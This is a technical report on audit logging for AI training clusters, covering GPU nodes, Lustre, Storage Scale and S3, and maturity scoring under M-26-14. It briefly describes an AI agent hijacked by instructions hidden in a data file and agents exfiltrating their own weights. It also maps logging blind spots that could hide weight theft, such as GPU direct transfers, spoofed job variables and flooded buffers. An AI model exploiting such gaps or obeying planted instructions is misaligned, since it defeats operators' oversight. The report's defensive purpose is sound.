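NIST is separately writing overlays for AI systems, which could fill this gap. On October 20, 2026, it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page, a September 29 executive order tells agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Earlier documents keep their old wording. The new abbreviation is awkward here because SP 800-53 already uses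 SI for system and information integrity controls, such as SI-4.

The project covers five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The overlays will be optional. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST (2026) moved the first drafts to the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June) and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project page still listed no public draft of any overlay after its October update.

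The January outline covers predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. It works through 11 sample controls, none from the audit family, and lists AU-2 and AU-6 only as further candidates, without tailored text. The closest it comes to logging advice is the entry for SI-4(2), on automated monitoring, which calls for tools that track interactions with all the data sets and algorithms used to train a model, and all activity associated with the model once it is in use. On a training cluster, tracking the data sets would require records of reads from the storage zone, a type of record that SP 800-234 ranks low.

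Two other entries are relevant to the theft of model weights. Under AC-6, on least privilege, NIST suggests that organizations consider giving each training pipeline and inference service its own identity. Audit records would then show which program read a checkpoint, instead of only a shared account. The entry for SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, is less helpful. It focuses on attackers who extract information by querying a deployed model, and it assumes that exfiltration may have less impact during development and training. An owner of valuable weights could reasonably dispute that assumption, because a training cluster holds complete copies of the model.

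The developer overlay, which NIST plans to publish as Interagency Report 8605C, matters most for such owners. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would map SP 800-53 controls to SP 800-218A, which covers secure software development for generative AI, and to the draft AI 800-1, which covers managing the misuse of powerful models. SP 800-218A identifies the model artifacts that are critical for security, so the mapping could attach logging controls to particular files. As of October, no outline of this overlay had been published, so it was not clear which logging controls it would include.

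*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, gives developers voluntary advice. Its ten practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors, and collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence. They refer to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk. The practices address incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's controls. This would include an agent copying its own weights out of a cluster on its own initiative, but not an intruder copying them out with an engineer's password.

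## Meeting the requirements on GPU nodes

AU-3 requires every audit record to contain six elements, but neither SP 800-53 nor NIST's guidance for supercomputers specifies which part of a GPU node should supply them. Several components on or around the node keep separate logs of different events.

| Component | Events it can record | Time and place | Source | Outcome | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
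| Linux audit service | Logins, program starts, file opens, use of administrator rights | Yes | Process, plus network address for remote logins | Success or failure | User account, plus the original login if set |
| Scheduler | Job submissions, starts and ends | Yes, with the list of nodes | Node that submitted the job | Exit status | Submitting account |
| Container runtime | Container starts and stops | Yes | Container image | Exit status | Container number, not always a user |
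| Management controller | Resets, power changes, logins to the controller | Yes, by its own clock | Network address, for logins | Usually | Controller account, often shared |
| Data processing unit | Network connections, bytes sent | Yes | Network address and port | Whether the connection opened | None |
| GPU driver | GPU load, memory use, errors | Yes, when software samples it | Process number | Errors only | None |

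The Linux audit service, auditd, comes closest to providing a complete record. When a program needs to open a file or start another program, it makes a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel compares the call with a list of rules and records it if a rule matches. The record can include a login ID, which stays with a session when the user switches accounts, so investigators can connect an administrator's command to the person who logged in.

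auditd's records are less useful on nodes that run containers. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) notes that auditd is older than containers and does not record which container or Kubernetes workload an event came from. Newer tools use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when a chosen event occurs. An eBPF program can add to the event record the ID number of the process's control group, which Linux uses to group the processes of one container or job.

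Many eBPF tools record a system call as it begins, before the kernel has decided whether to allow it, so they need a second program to record the outcome. Houssel and colleagues found that this roughly doubles the work per event. Programs attached to the kernel's own security checks need to run only once. They also prevent attackers from evading monitoring by changing a filename after the tool has read it but before the kernel uses it.

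The GPU driver can report how busy each GPU is and which processes are using it, but it does not identify the user. The audit service can record which account opened the GPU, but it misses most of the work that follows because programs send it to the GPU without further system calls. Performance tools fill some of this gap. *ARGUS* (2026) traces computations on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs without changes to the training code, and *Flare* (2025) times training operations at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Neither is designed to gather evidence against a user. ARGUS, for example, loads its tracing through environment variables, which the person submitting a job can usually change.

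GPU measurements can still reveal misuse. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that detects training from such measurements alone. On multi-GPU data center nodes, it correctly classified 98–100% of workloads of previously unseen types. A security team could use it to find unscheduled training, but would need other records to identify who started it.

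None of the six components records a program reading weights from GPU memory. The program could then send the weights to another node by direct memory access. Guo and colleagues warn in NIST's 2024 guide to supercomputer security that this kind of access may bypass the kernel and its protections, so auditd would probably miss the transfer. A data processing unit could count the bytes only if the traffic passed through it, and many clusters connect their GPUs through separate network cards. In those clusters, the logs might show only that the program started.

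### Finding the person behind a process

M-26-14 requires identifying who performed an operation. This is difficult on a cluster because one job can start thousands of processes on hundreds of nodes, often under a service account, which belongs to a program or team instead of a person. The account name in a node's record may therefore not identify the person responsible. Investigators have to join the node's record to the scheduler's record by job number.

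| Record | Contents | Link to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| GPU node | At 03:20:11 UTC, a process under the account train-svc connected to an outside address | Control group 7731 |
| Job table on the same node | Control group 7731 belongs to job 51822 | Job number |
| Scheduler | Account train-svc submitted job 51822 at 22:05 from the second login node and received 500 nodes | Account, time and login node |
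| Login node | An engineer logged in at 21:58 and switched to train-svc at 22:04 | |

The job table, which links each control group to its job, is the easiest record to lose. Linux deletes a job's control group when the job ends and later reuses process numbers, so the node must save this link when the job starts. An agency with several clusters should also record the cluster's name, because two schedulers can issue the same job number.

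Audit rules can miss jobs entirely. An example rule in Red Hat's *Is there any system performance penalty to enable auditing?* records program starts only for processes with a login ID, which reduces log volume on an ordinary server. On a GPU node, the scheduler's software usually starts at boot, without a login, and the job processes it launches may have no login ID unless the site configures one. If an operator copied that rule, the audit service could run correctly but record nothing about training jobs.

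The chain also breaks if the job did not start from a login session. Guo and colleagues describe web portals that let users reach a cluster, and scheduling software that acts on users' behalf. If a portal submits every job under its own account, the scheduler records only the portal's account. The portal then has to record who requested each job and pass that name along with it, for example in a comment field.

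Even a complete chain depends on how the scheduler checks identities. Most Slurm sites use a separate program, MUNGE, for this. In 2026, SchedMD, which develops Slurm, warned of a flaw in MUNGE and told sites to treat it as seriously as one that gives a local user full administrator rights. An attacker who used the flaw to obtain the MUNGE key could probably submit jobs in other users' names, and the scheduler would record the wrong person. Sites that use Slurm's built-in authentication were unaffected.

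Joining records is much easier when they are all in one place. Shrader (2024) describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory combines Slurm, system and network logs in Splunk so that staff can correlate them.

### When an AI agent submits the job

AI agents that run experiments for researchers add another identity problem. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes agents on Slurm clusters that inherit a researcher's credentials, scheduler permissions and access to every project the researcher can open. If instructions hidden in a shared data file caused such an agent to read another project's checkpoint, the audit record would contain all six elements but look the same as if the researcher had read the checkpoint deliberately.

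Li and colleagues built a system that gives each agent a signed profile of the files, network addresses and tools that its task requires, tied to its Slurm job number. Software on each node checks the agent's actions against the profile. A reviewer can use the job number to separate the agent's jobs from the researcher's own in the logs. But this only works if the site knows about the agent, and a researcher could start one from an ordinary login session without telling anyone.

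Federal guidance on logging AI agents' actions is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues propose a project to work out how organizations can distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a specific user, and log its actions under its own identity. They list existing standards that might help, including OAuth, which lets a user delegate limited rights to software, and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. They also ask how to trace an agent's action back to the human who authorized it, which is the main question for a cluster's audit records.

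NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has released a summary of the comments on the paper and is still taking feedback, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper lists office work, security and software development as potential uses, but not supercomputing.

Operators can already give each AI agent its own account, with access only to the projects it needs, and link that account to the responsible researcher in the scheduler's database. An agency can use AU-3(1) to require the researcher's name in audit records. Each job record should also include the number of the job that submitted it, because an agent's job may submit further jobs.

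### Why operators resist logging software on GPU nodes

Operators often accept logging on login and management nodes but resist it on GPU nodes. On HPE's Cray supercomputers, for instance, host audit logging is optional and off by default, and the extra load falls on the non-compute nodes, according to HPE's *Audit Logs*. Wilson (2021) writes in *Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes* that clusters built for fast research are unlikely to adopt a monitoring tool that reduces performance by even 1% or 2%. On the example cluster, a 1% loss is equivalent to losing 80 GPUs.

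In each training step, every node processes its share of the data, and the nodes then combine their results before starting the next step. A small delay on one node therefore delays all of them.

If each of N nodes independently has a probability p of a logging delay in any one step, the chance that at least one node delays the step is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is about 63%. To keep the share of delayed steps below 1% on 1,000 nodes, each node could be delayed in only about one step in 100,000.

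The same calculation shows why a small test can be misleading. If a step takes one second and a logging delay lasts 20 milliseconds, the average loss is 0.002% on a single node, which is too small to notice, and about 0.016% on eight nodes. On 1,000 nodes it is about 1.3%, equivalent to losing roughly 100 of the cluster's 8,000 GPUs.

This simple model probably overstates the slowdown. Training programs usually queue work for the GPU in advance, so a short pause in the node's main processor may end before the GPU runs out of work. Operators can also reserve a few processor cores for logging. If all nodes sent their records at the same moment, the delays would overlap and the chance of a late step would fall to about p, but the log service would receive 1,000 transfers at once.

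*DenyRoot* (Holanda Rusu, 2026), a presentation from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), explains how auditd can cause such delays. Processor cores compete for a lock when they add records to a queue, and auditd writes the records to disk. Sending records off the node uses network capacity that the job's own messages may need. The most serious problem is a full queue, because the kernel then makes the program that triggered the record wait until auditd catches up.

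### Measured overheads

The table lists tests of logging and tracing tools, most of them published in 2025 or 2026.

| Tool | What it records | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call monitoring (Holanda Rusu) | System calls in general | Preliminary tests for supercomputers | Up to 11% |
| DenyRoot (Holanda Rusu) | Attempts to change user identity | Molecular simulations on up to eight GPU nodes | Under 0.25% |
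| SPADE, built on auditd (Houssel and colleagues) | System calls | Virtual machine starting 50,000 short programs | 13.4% more processor time, with 91–99% of records lost across the tests |
| eAudit, built on eBPF (Houssel and colleagues) | 81 system calls | Virtual machine handling network connections and writing files | 5.9% and 12% more processor time, with no records lost |
| AEGIS (Li and colleagues) | File access, connections, program starts | One 256-core server repeating a single type of call | 24% on file opens, 28% on reads, 4% on connections |
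| Four eBPF scripts (Wilson) | Domain lookups, account changes, tunnels, outside connections | Standard supercomputer benchmark on one to eight nodes without GPUs | At most 0.41% on up to four nodes; inconclusive on eight |
| *Flare* | Timing of training operations | Language model training on 1,024 GPUs | 0.43% |

Li and colleagues' test only repeated one type of call, so they treat 28% as an upper bound on overhead, not as the slowdown of a real program. A GPU node spends most of its time on calculations that involve few system calls. In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), monitors added 61 to 432 nanoseconds to a file open or close that otherwise takes 1,318. At 200 such calls a second, even the slowest monitor would use less than 0.01% of one processor core's time.

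Hooks in the GPUs' communication software add similarly little overhead. *NCCLbpf* (2026) measured 80 to 130 nanoseconds per call, about 0.03% of the time eight GPUs need for a large exchange of data.

The average overhead per record is thus a minor concern for training. Rare, long delays caused by problems such as a full queue or a slow disk matter much more, and most of these tests were too small to show their effect. Wilson's eight-node runs ranged from a 1.62% loss to a 1.46% gain in performance, which he attributes to factors such as temperature and network congestion. Li and colleagues estimated 4% overhead for 500 agents, but in a controlled study rather than on a real cluster. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) tested only single nodes and left larger clusters to future work.

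Only Flare's test, which probably used 128 servers, approached the scale of the example cluster, and Flare records performance data instead of audit records. An agency that wants to know how much auditing slows training on 1,000 nodes will probably have to run the same job with and without it, and compare the slowest steps as well as the average.

The lost records are at least as worrying as the slowdowns. SPADE used more processor time than any other tool in the program-starting test and still missed most of the events. A cluster could lose speed to logging and yet have few records to give investigators.

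### How much the nodes would write

The log volume depends on the audit rules. If each GPU node writes 200 records a second at 500 bytes each, which is an assumed rate and not a measured one, it would write 8.64 gigabytes a day. The 1,000 GPU nodes together would write 8.64 terabytes a day. That is about 17 billion records a day, more than the 13 billion that one entire agency told GAO it collects.

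Under M-26-14's minimum of 12 months, the cluster would need about 3.2 petabytes of log storage before compression, half of it searchable. The total is proportional to the assumed record rate, so at 10 records a second it would be about 160 terabytes.

Selective rules are therefore essential. Steve Grubb of Red Hat warns in *overhead of auditd* (2019) that auditing every system call of every program "will kill your system". Filtering also adds the least overhead when it happens early. Houssel and colleagues ran the same workload in two containers but wanted records from only one. In the process test, an eBPF program attached to that container alone added 0.45% overhead, compared with 1.66% when the tool recorded both containers and discarded the unwanted records later.

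Filters also need to exclude the job's normal traffic between nodes. Wilson's scripts logged all the simulated attacks, but the script for domain lookups also logged the benchmark's nodes looking up one another. On 1,000 nodes, these entries could easily hide a lookup of an attacker's server.

Each node also needs a buffer to hold records while the central log service is down. At the assumed rate, a four-hour outage requires 1.44 gigabytes per node, a small share of a GPU server's memory, so even a diskless node could hold the buffer in memory. After the outage, the nodes would hold 1.44 terabytes in total. If the service could receive records at twice the normal rate, it would take another four hours to catch up, and alerts based on the delayed records would be late.

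An intruder could fill the buffer much faster. A program that triggered 20,000 records a second would use up 1.44 gigabytes in under two and a half minutes. Operators can limit the damage by reserving part of the buffer for important records, such as logins and administrators' commands. Boelen's *Tuning auditd* recommends monitoring the audit system's count of lost events, which should be at or close to zero. The central log service should collect that count from every node, because a node that drops most of its records may otherwise look like one with little activity.

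### Collecting records outside the host

Records can instead come from devices that do not depend on the node's operating system. The scheduler already records jobs this way, and the management controller records resets. A data processing unit can use its own processors to record the network traffic that passes through it, and network monitoring equipment can record traffic across a whole cluster. *400 Gbps Observability* (Zambrino, 2025) lists minimizing the impact on performance as a challenge of monitoring the network at CSCS, whose flagship system has more than 4,000 nodes.

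Monitoring the network from a separate device avoids most of the delays and is harder to disable. An intruder with administrator rights on a node can stop auditd, but cannot stop the network monitor without breaking into another device. That protection is weaker if the same administrator account also controls the data processing unit.

Network records don't include the user's identity, but the scheduler's records can often supply it. Large training jobs usually have nodes to themselves, so the node's address and the time identify the job, and the job number identifies the account. If several jobs share a node, these records cannot show which job opened a connection. *DART* (Narang, Inukonda and Tamma, 2025) proposes identity-aware network flows for supercomputers, which would address this problem.

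Outside devices also miss activity inside the server. A data processing unit cannot show that a user gained administrator rights or copied a checkpoint from one local drive to another. Encryption hides the content of network traffic, though not its volume or destination. *No Provenance Left Behind* (2025) cites DPUaudit, a hybrid design in which a data processing unit pulls audit data from the host with overhead its designers describe as near zero. The host's kernel presumably still has to produce the data, so an intruder who controlled the kernel could falsify it.

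A mixture of recording methods is probably the most practical arrangement for the example cluster. Auditd or a narrow eBPF tool on each GPU node would record logins, program starts by interactive users, and the use of administrator rights. The storage servers would record file access, and the scheduler, management controllers, data processing units and network monitors would record other events. If this cut each GPU node to 10 records a second, the nodes together would write 432 gigabytes a day instead of 8.64 terabytes, and a four-hour buffer on each node would need only 72 megabytes. Direct transfers from GPU memory would still be largely unrecorded.

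## Meeting the requirements on parallel storage

A GPU node's logs can show who ran a program, but often not which checkpoint files it read, so an agency also needs storage records. Two of the activities that Vought requires logs to support in M-26-14 depend especially on these records: identifying the items that somebody accessed, modified or destroyed, and determining the quantity and types of data that an incident affected. NIST's overlay for supercomputers gives storage a low logging priority, even though storage holds most of the lasting copies of a model.

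### Where a parallel file system can make a record

A parallel file system divides its work among three kinds of machine. Metadata servers keep file names, directories, permissions and each file's layout, which lists the file's pieces and their locations. Data servers store the pieces. Clients are the machines that use the files, such as the GPU servers and login nodes in the example cluster. Guo and colleagues list Lustre and GPFS among the common systems. Lustre is open source, and IBM now sells GPFS as Storage Scale.

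To read a file in Lustre, a client fetches the file's layout from a metadata server and then contacts the data servers directly, according to the operations manual (Lustre, 2017). An administrator can spread one large file over many data servers, which send their parts at the same time.

Suppose a thief on a login node copies a checkpoint file. The login node sends a metadata server a request to open the file, requests the pieces from the data servers, and then reports that it has closed the file. Each machine could log the copying, but the logs would contain different information.

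| Machine | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The program, user and file for each open and read | Activity after an intruder disables its logging |
| Metadata server | The opening, closing, creation, renaming and deletion of files, with the client's address | How much of the file the client read |
| Data server | The size of each transfer, with the client's address | The filename, unless it looks the name up |

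Recording that a file was opened is much easier than recording how many bytes were read from it. An open is a single request to a server that already has the file's name and permissions. Reading the file can take hundreds of transfers from many servers, each of which holds numbered pieces instead of named files. Byte counts would also be imprecise. Clients keep recently used data in memory, so a second program on the same machine may read a file without causing any transfer. Clients also fetch data in advance that no program uses.

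### Lustre

Lustre's metadata servers write file events to a log called the changelog, but only after an administrator registers a reader, a program that collects the records. By default, Lustre then logs creations, deletions, renames and attribute changes, but not opens or denied opens. A default changelog would show that someone had deleted a checkpoint, but probably not that someone had copied one.

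The default set includes closes, but *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (Buisson, 2017), a presentation from the storage company DDN, lists a change that records a close if Lustre recorded the open. Reading a file without writing to it therefore probably leaves no close record either, unless open logging is on.

An administrator can add the missing events with one setting. The log entry for each file opening then includes the time, the file's identifier, the user and group numbers, the client's network address, and whether the user opened the file for reading or writing. The Lustre manual gives the example of medical data, whose administrators may need to know which doctors opened a given record.

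Several details of the feature could still leave gaps on an AI cluster:

- The setting applies to one metadata target (a unit of metadata storage) at a time. The manual mentions a production system with 40 of them, and an administrator who missed one would leave its directories without open records.
- The manual's sample open record contains a file identifier but no filename. Lustre can translate the identifier while the file exists, but clusters routinely delete old checkpoints. After a deletion, investigators would need the file's creation record, which contains both, so an agency should keep creation records at least as long as open records.
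- Lustre logs an open only once per user and access mode until that user closes the file. If an evaluation job holds a weight file open for reading under a service account, a thief using the same account could open the file without creating a new record.
- Administrators can exempt groups of clients, such as backup servers, to keep them from flooding the log. An intruder on an exempt server would leave no record of reading a checkpoint there.
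- Lustre deletes records once all registered readers have finished with them. The agency must copy them elsewhere to meet the 12-month minimum in M-26-14.

The changelog also gives limited information about modified files. It mostly logs metadata changes and does not log changes to file content, as Degremont (2021) explained on the developers' mailing list in *Lustre log question(s)*. It could show that somebody had written to a weight file, which is enough to identify the modified item, but investigators would need a clean copy to find out what had changed.

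A separate Lustre feature called jobstats, also off by default, measures how much data each job reads and writes. The data servers total the bytes under the scheduler's job number. The totals cover the whole job, so they don't show which file the bytes came from. If the open records show that a job opened only one checkpoint, and jobstats shows that it read 2 terabytes, an investigator can reasonably conclude that it read the whole model.

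Jobstats is weaker evidence against a deliberate thief, because the client takes the job number from an environment variable in the user's own process. A thief could change that variable and attribute the reads to someone else's job.

### IBM Storage Scale

Storage Scale's file audit logging is also optional. An administrator enables it for each file system with a command that sets the events to log and the number of days to keep them, according to IBM's *mmaudit command*. The feature comes only with certain editions, so some sites would have to pay for an upgrade first.

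Once enabled, IBM's file audit logging records more about reading than Lustre does by default. IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions*, which covers version 5.0.5, lists nine events. The open event includes opening a file for reading, but no event covers reading the data itself. According to IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging*, each record can contain the file's path, the node, the user number and the process number. The close record adds the file's size. If a thief opened and closed a 2-gigabyte file, the record would show the file's size but not whether the thief read all of it or only the first few kilobytes.

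IBM added a record of denied access in version 5.1.0, according to *What's new with 5.1.0* (2020). Denied attempts can reveal an intruder exploring the file system before they find an account with the right permissions. IBM's *Documentation Index* shows that the current release, 6.0.1, still includes file audit logging.

The feature protects its logs well by default. IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging* describes a dedicated fileset (a section of the file system that administrators manage as a unit), where the software can add to the current log file but not rewrite it. When it starts a new log file, it compresses the old one and makes it immutable for the retention period. An agency would still be wise to copy the logs outside the cluster, because the only copy would otherwise be on the same file system as the data it describes.

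### Amazon S3

Some organizations keep checkpoints or finished models in an object store, a service that holds whole files ("objects") and delivers them in response to web requests. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two ways to log access to S3, one of the best-known object stores.

CloudTrail, the general audit log for AWS services, does not record reads, writes or deletions of S3 objects by default, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. AWS classifies these as data events. Customers pay extra to log them, and AWS's *Logging data events* warns that the volume is often high. An agency with CloudTrail running could therefore wrongly assume that it has a record of who downloaded its model weights.

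The other option is server access logging, which a customer turns on for each bucket (a container for objects). The sample in AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* shows that its records include the bytes sent and the size of the object, so they come closest to meeting M-26-14's requirement to determine the quantity of data affected. But AWS delivers these records on a best-effort basis, and AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says they are "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests".

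AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* also says that server access logs can take a few hours to arrive, while CloudTrail delivers data events every five minutes. A thief with a steady 10-gigabit connection could download a 2-terabyte checkpoint in about 27 minutes, so an alert based on server access logs would probably come after the theft. Unlike server access logs, CloudTrail supports integrity checks on its log files, and it records sessions in more detail.

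An agency that stores weights in S3 should probably turn on both CloudTrail data events and server access logs. The data events would identify who read the weights and trigger an alert, and the access logs would help measure how much data was taken.

### Confirming who read the file

A parallel file system may record a false user number. Guo and colleagues explain that a supercomputer's file system usually relies on the operating systems of the nodes that mount it to enforce access control. They warn that a rogue machine able to mount the file system would control all its data. An intruder with administrator rights on one GPU server could therefore switch to an engineer's account and open a checkpoint, and Lustre would record the engineer's user number.

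The record would still contain the GPU server's network address, which the intruder cannot change by switching accounts. Investigators can compare the address and time with the scheduler's records. If the engineer had no job on that server, somebody else was probably using the engineer's identity. The check is weaker if the intruder chooses a server where the engineer has a job running.

Cryptographic authentication provides stronger evidence. Buisson lists Kerberos among the security features that Lustre supports. With Kerberos, a central server issues each user a temporary credential, which the storage servers can check instead of trusting the identity the client reports. An intruder who controlled a node could still steal the credentials of users active on it, but could not impersonate a user who had never logged in there.

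An intruder's ability to tamper with records also depends on which machine creates them. Lustre's metadata servers write the changelog, so an intruder on a GPU server may be able to falsify the name in a record but cannot easily stop the metadata server from writing one. Storage Scale generates each event on the node that serves the file operation. If that node is the compromised GPU server, the intruder might be able to suppress the record.

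S3 avoids part of this problem because it checks a cryptographic signature on each authenticated request. However, someone with a stolen credential can still produce a valid signature, and many jobs may share one role (a set of permissions that several users or programs can adopt). AWS notes that server access logs don't show how someone took on a role or whether they used multi-factor authentication. Customers need CloudTrail's data events for those details.

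### How many records a checkpoint produces

The following figures for the example cluster are assumptions. A training job saves a 2-terabyte checkpoint every 30 minutes as 1,000 files of 2 gigabytes each, and each audit record is 500 bytes. File-level logging creates one record each time the job opens or closes a file. Transfer-level logging creates one record for each 4 MiB (about 4.2 megabytes) that moves between a client and a data server.

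| | File-level | Transfer-level |
|---|---|---|
| Records per checkpoint | 2,000 | About 477,000 |
| Records per day | 96,000 | About 23 million |
| Log volume per day | 48 megabytes | About 11 gigabytes |
| Log volume over 12 months | About 18 gigabytes | About 4.2 terabytes |

Even transfer-level logging would be manageable if limited to checkpoints, since it would add under 3% to the 432 gigabytes a day that the cluster's GPU nodes would write under the selective rules described earlier. The records would arrive in bursts, though. If the job wrote each checkpoint in one minute, the data servers would together produce about 8,000 records a second during that minute.

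Lustre's changelog and Storage Scale's audit log have no event for individual transfers, so an operator would have to build or buy something else to record the bytes read from a model. This is a harder problem than the volume of data to log.

Most of the records in the table come from the training job routinely writing its own checkpoints. Reads are much rarer and occur when a job restarts after a failure, when staff evaluate a model, or when somebody copies it. Copying one checkpoint adds only about 2,000 records to the day's 96,000, but they stand out because they show files opened for reading. A security team could set an alert for when an account that does not normally restart or evaluate models opens a checkpoint file for reading.

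Reading training data can produce far more records than writing checkpoints. If each of the 1,000 GPU servers opened 100 small image files a second, the cluster would generate 200,000 open and close records a second. At 500 bytes each, that is 8.64 terabytes a day, or 180,000 times the file-level volume from checkpoints. A job that read its text from a few large files would produce far less.

If one rule covers the whole file system, an operator must either store a record of every file open or stop logging opens everywhere, including for the weights. Separate rules for checkpoint directories largely avoid this problem, because the operator can log every open, close, rename and deletion there and log training data more sparingly.

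Storage Scale can audit selected filesets, and CloudTrail can log only objects whose names start with a given prefix. Lustre has a separate event list for each metadata target, so an operator could put the checkpoint directories on their own target and log file opens only there.

M-26-14 makes no exception for training data, so a civilian agency still needs some record of access to it. The agency could have each job record the names of the data sets it loads and link that list to the job number. It would need to decide in its logging plan whether such a list adequately identifies the items accessed. For sensitive data, such as medical records, it would probably also need to log every time a file is opened.

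Under directory rules, if an engineer copies a checkpoint into a personal folder, the log records the first read but not later reads of the copy. Moving the file within the same file system is worse, because a thief may be able to take it out of the audited directory without opening it. The operator therefore needs to log renames and should use permissions to stop ordinary accounts from moving weight files.

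### Intermediate methods

Some storage products record more than a file's opening without logging every transfer. In Dell's OneFS, the record of a file's closing includes the total bytes read and written since it was opened, according to Dell's *List of Isilon Audit Payload Values*. On the example cluster, this would show how much data was transferred, with about as many records as file-level logging. An agency buying storage for weights could reasonably require such a field.

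Other vendors reduce the volume by merging records. HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream* describes an interval during which repeated reads of one file by the same user from the same address produce only one record. The merged record still identifies the file, but a second copy made during the interval would not be recorded separately.

WEKA, another vendor of high-speed storage, leaves auditing off by default. According to WEKA's *Audit and forwarding management*, the "read" audit category covers only listing the contents of a directory. Opening a file comes under the "open" category, so an administrator who selected only "read" to monitor copying would get no record of anyone opening a weight file.

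WEKA's system also sends a record when it may have lost audit events, with estimates of when the gap began and ended. An agency whose storage lacks this feature could create and open a test file every few minutes and raise an alert if the expected records do not arrive.

### The measured cost

Buisson tested auditing on a Lustre file system with one metadata server and 32 client machines. Creating 10,000 files produced 30,000 changelog entries, reading them produced 20,000 more, and deleting them produced another 10,000. As a rule of thumb, Buisson allows 125 bytes per entry. At those rates, writing and later deleting the example cluster's 48,000 daily checkpoint files would produce about 24 megabytes of changelog a day.

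The effect of auditing on speed depends on the workload. In the test with 32 clients, which pushed the metadata storage to its limit, the changelog file became the bottleneck when auditing was on. For workloads that open and create many files, Buisson suggests putting the changelog on a separate device or in memory. Keeping it in memory would be risky for an agency, because a server crash could erase records before a reader collects them.

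According to the Lustre manual, the slowdown occurs because opening a file to read it normally requires no write to the metadata storage, but recording the open does. This matters most for training data, where a job may open huge numbers of files without changing any.

Checkpoints should cause little trouble. According to the manual, production metadata servers handle 100,000 file creations a second, so creating one checkpoint's 1,000 files every half hour would use about 1% of one second's capacity. However, published measurements are scarce, and Buisson's date from 2017.

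### Which demands the storage can meet

None of the three main systems meets either M-26-14 requirement by default. An administrator must turn on at least one feature in each system, and the table shows what each can then provide.

| What the logs must show | Lustre | IBM Storage Scale | Amazon S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files somebody changed or deleted | Yes, after registering a reader | Yes, with auditing enabled | Yes, with data events enabled |
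| Files somebody opened or read | Yes, after also adding open events | Yes, with auditing enabled | Yes, with data events enabled |
| Bytes read from each file | No, only totals per job | No, only the file's size | Yes, in server access logs, which may be incomplete |
| Type of data | No | No | No |

The missing byte counts matter less for weights. If the logs show that an intruder opened all 1,000 files of a checkpoint for reading, the agency should assume that the intruder has the whole model. The file sizes then give an upper limit of 2 terabytes on the data taken. An exact count would matter more if the intruder had opened only some of the files, or if the agency had to decide whether a brief read of a file amounted to theft.

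The storage system logs a path or an identifier and cannot be set to log the type of data, so the agency must maintain an inventory showing which directories hold model weights, personal information or public data. This is easy if jobs save checkpoints only in designated directories, but much harder if engineers can save them anywhere.

These logs also miss checkpoints that a job writes to a GPU server's own drive before moving them to shared storage. The server's Linux audit service can record who opens those files, so an operator who uses it only for logins and administrators' commands should add a rule for the local checkpoint directory.

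## Scoring a GPU cluster on the 2026 maturity model

The example cluster's scores on M-26-14's five elements vary widely depending on choices that the memorandum leaves to the agency. These scores are illustrative and not an official assessment.

### What counts as an asset

The collection coverage element is the share of assets in the system's inventory whose required logs are searchable and retrievable. M-26-14 refers to hardware and software assets but does not define the term.

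Suppose the agency collects logs from the 1,000 GPU servers, the 40 storage servers and the 10 login and management nodes, but not from the switches, management controllers or data processing units. If every device is a separate asset, 1,050 of 3,200 assets (32.8%) have usable logs, short of the 50% needed for Level 1. If a GPU server, its controller and its data processing unit count as one asset, the cluster has 1,200 assets and coverage is 87.5%, enough for Level 2. With the same logs, the agency would either miss the December 2026 deadline for Level 1 or meet the February 2027 deadline for Level 2 early.

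The agency's logging plan also affects the count, because it determines which logs each asset must supply. If the plan requires controller logs and the agency treats each controller as part of its server, none of the GPU servers has all its required logs. If the agency listed three programs on each of the 1,050 servers as separate assets and had usable logs from all of them, it would add 3,150 covered assets.

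| What the agency counts | Assets | With usable logs | Coverage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each GPU server as one asset, with controller logs required | 1,200 | 50 | 4.2% | 0 |
| Every device separately | 3,200 | 1,050 | 32.8% | 0 |
| Every device, plus three programs per server | 6,350 | 4,200 | 66.1% | 1 |
| Each GPU server as one asset, with controller logs not required | 1,200 | 1,050 | 87.5% | 2 |

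CISA's Logging Reference Architecture probably has no rule for counting assets, since Barmettler, Edwards and Help Net Security all describe its contents and none mentions one.

*Improving Asset Visibility and Vulnerability Detection on Federal Networks*, a binding CISA directive from October 2022, requires civilian agencies to search their networks for assets every seven days. For that purpose, it defines an asset as any device or virtual machine that has an IP address and is reachable over a network, except short-lived items such as containers. A management controller or data processing unit with its own address would therefore count as a separate asset.

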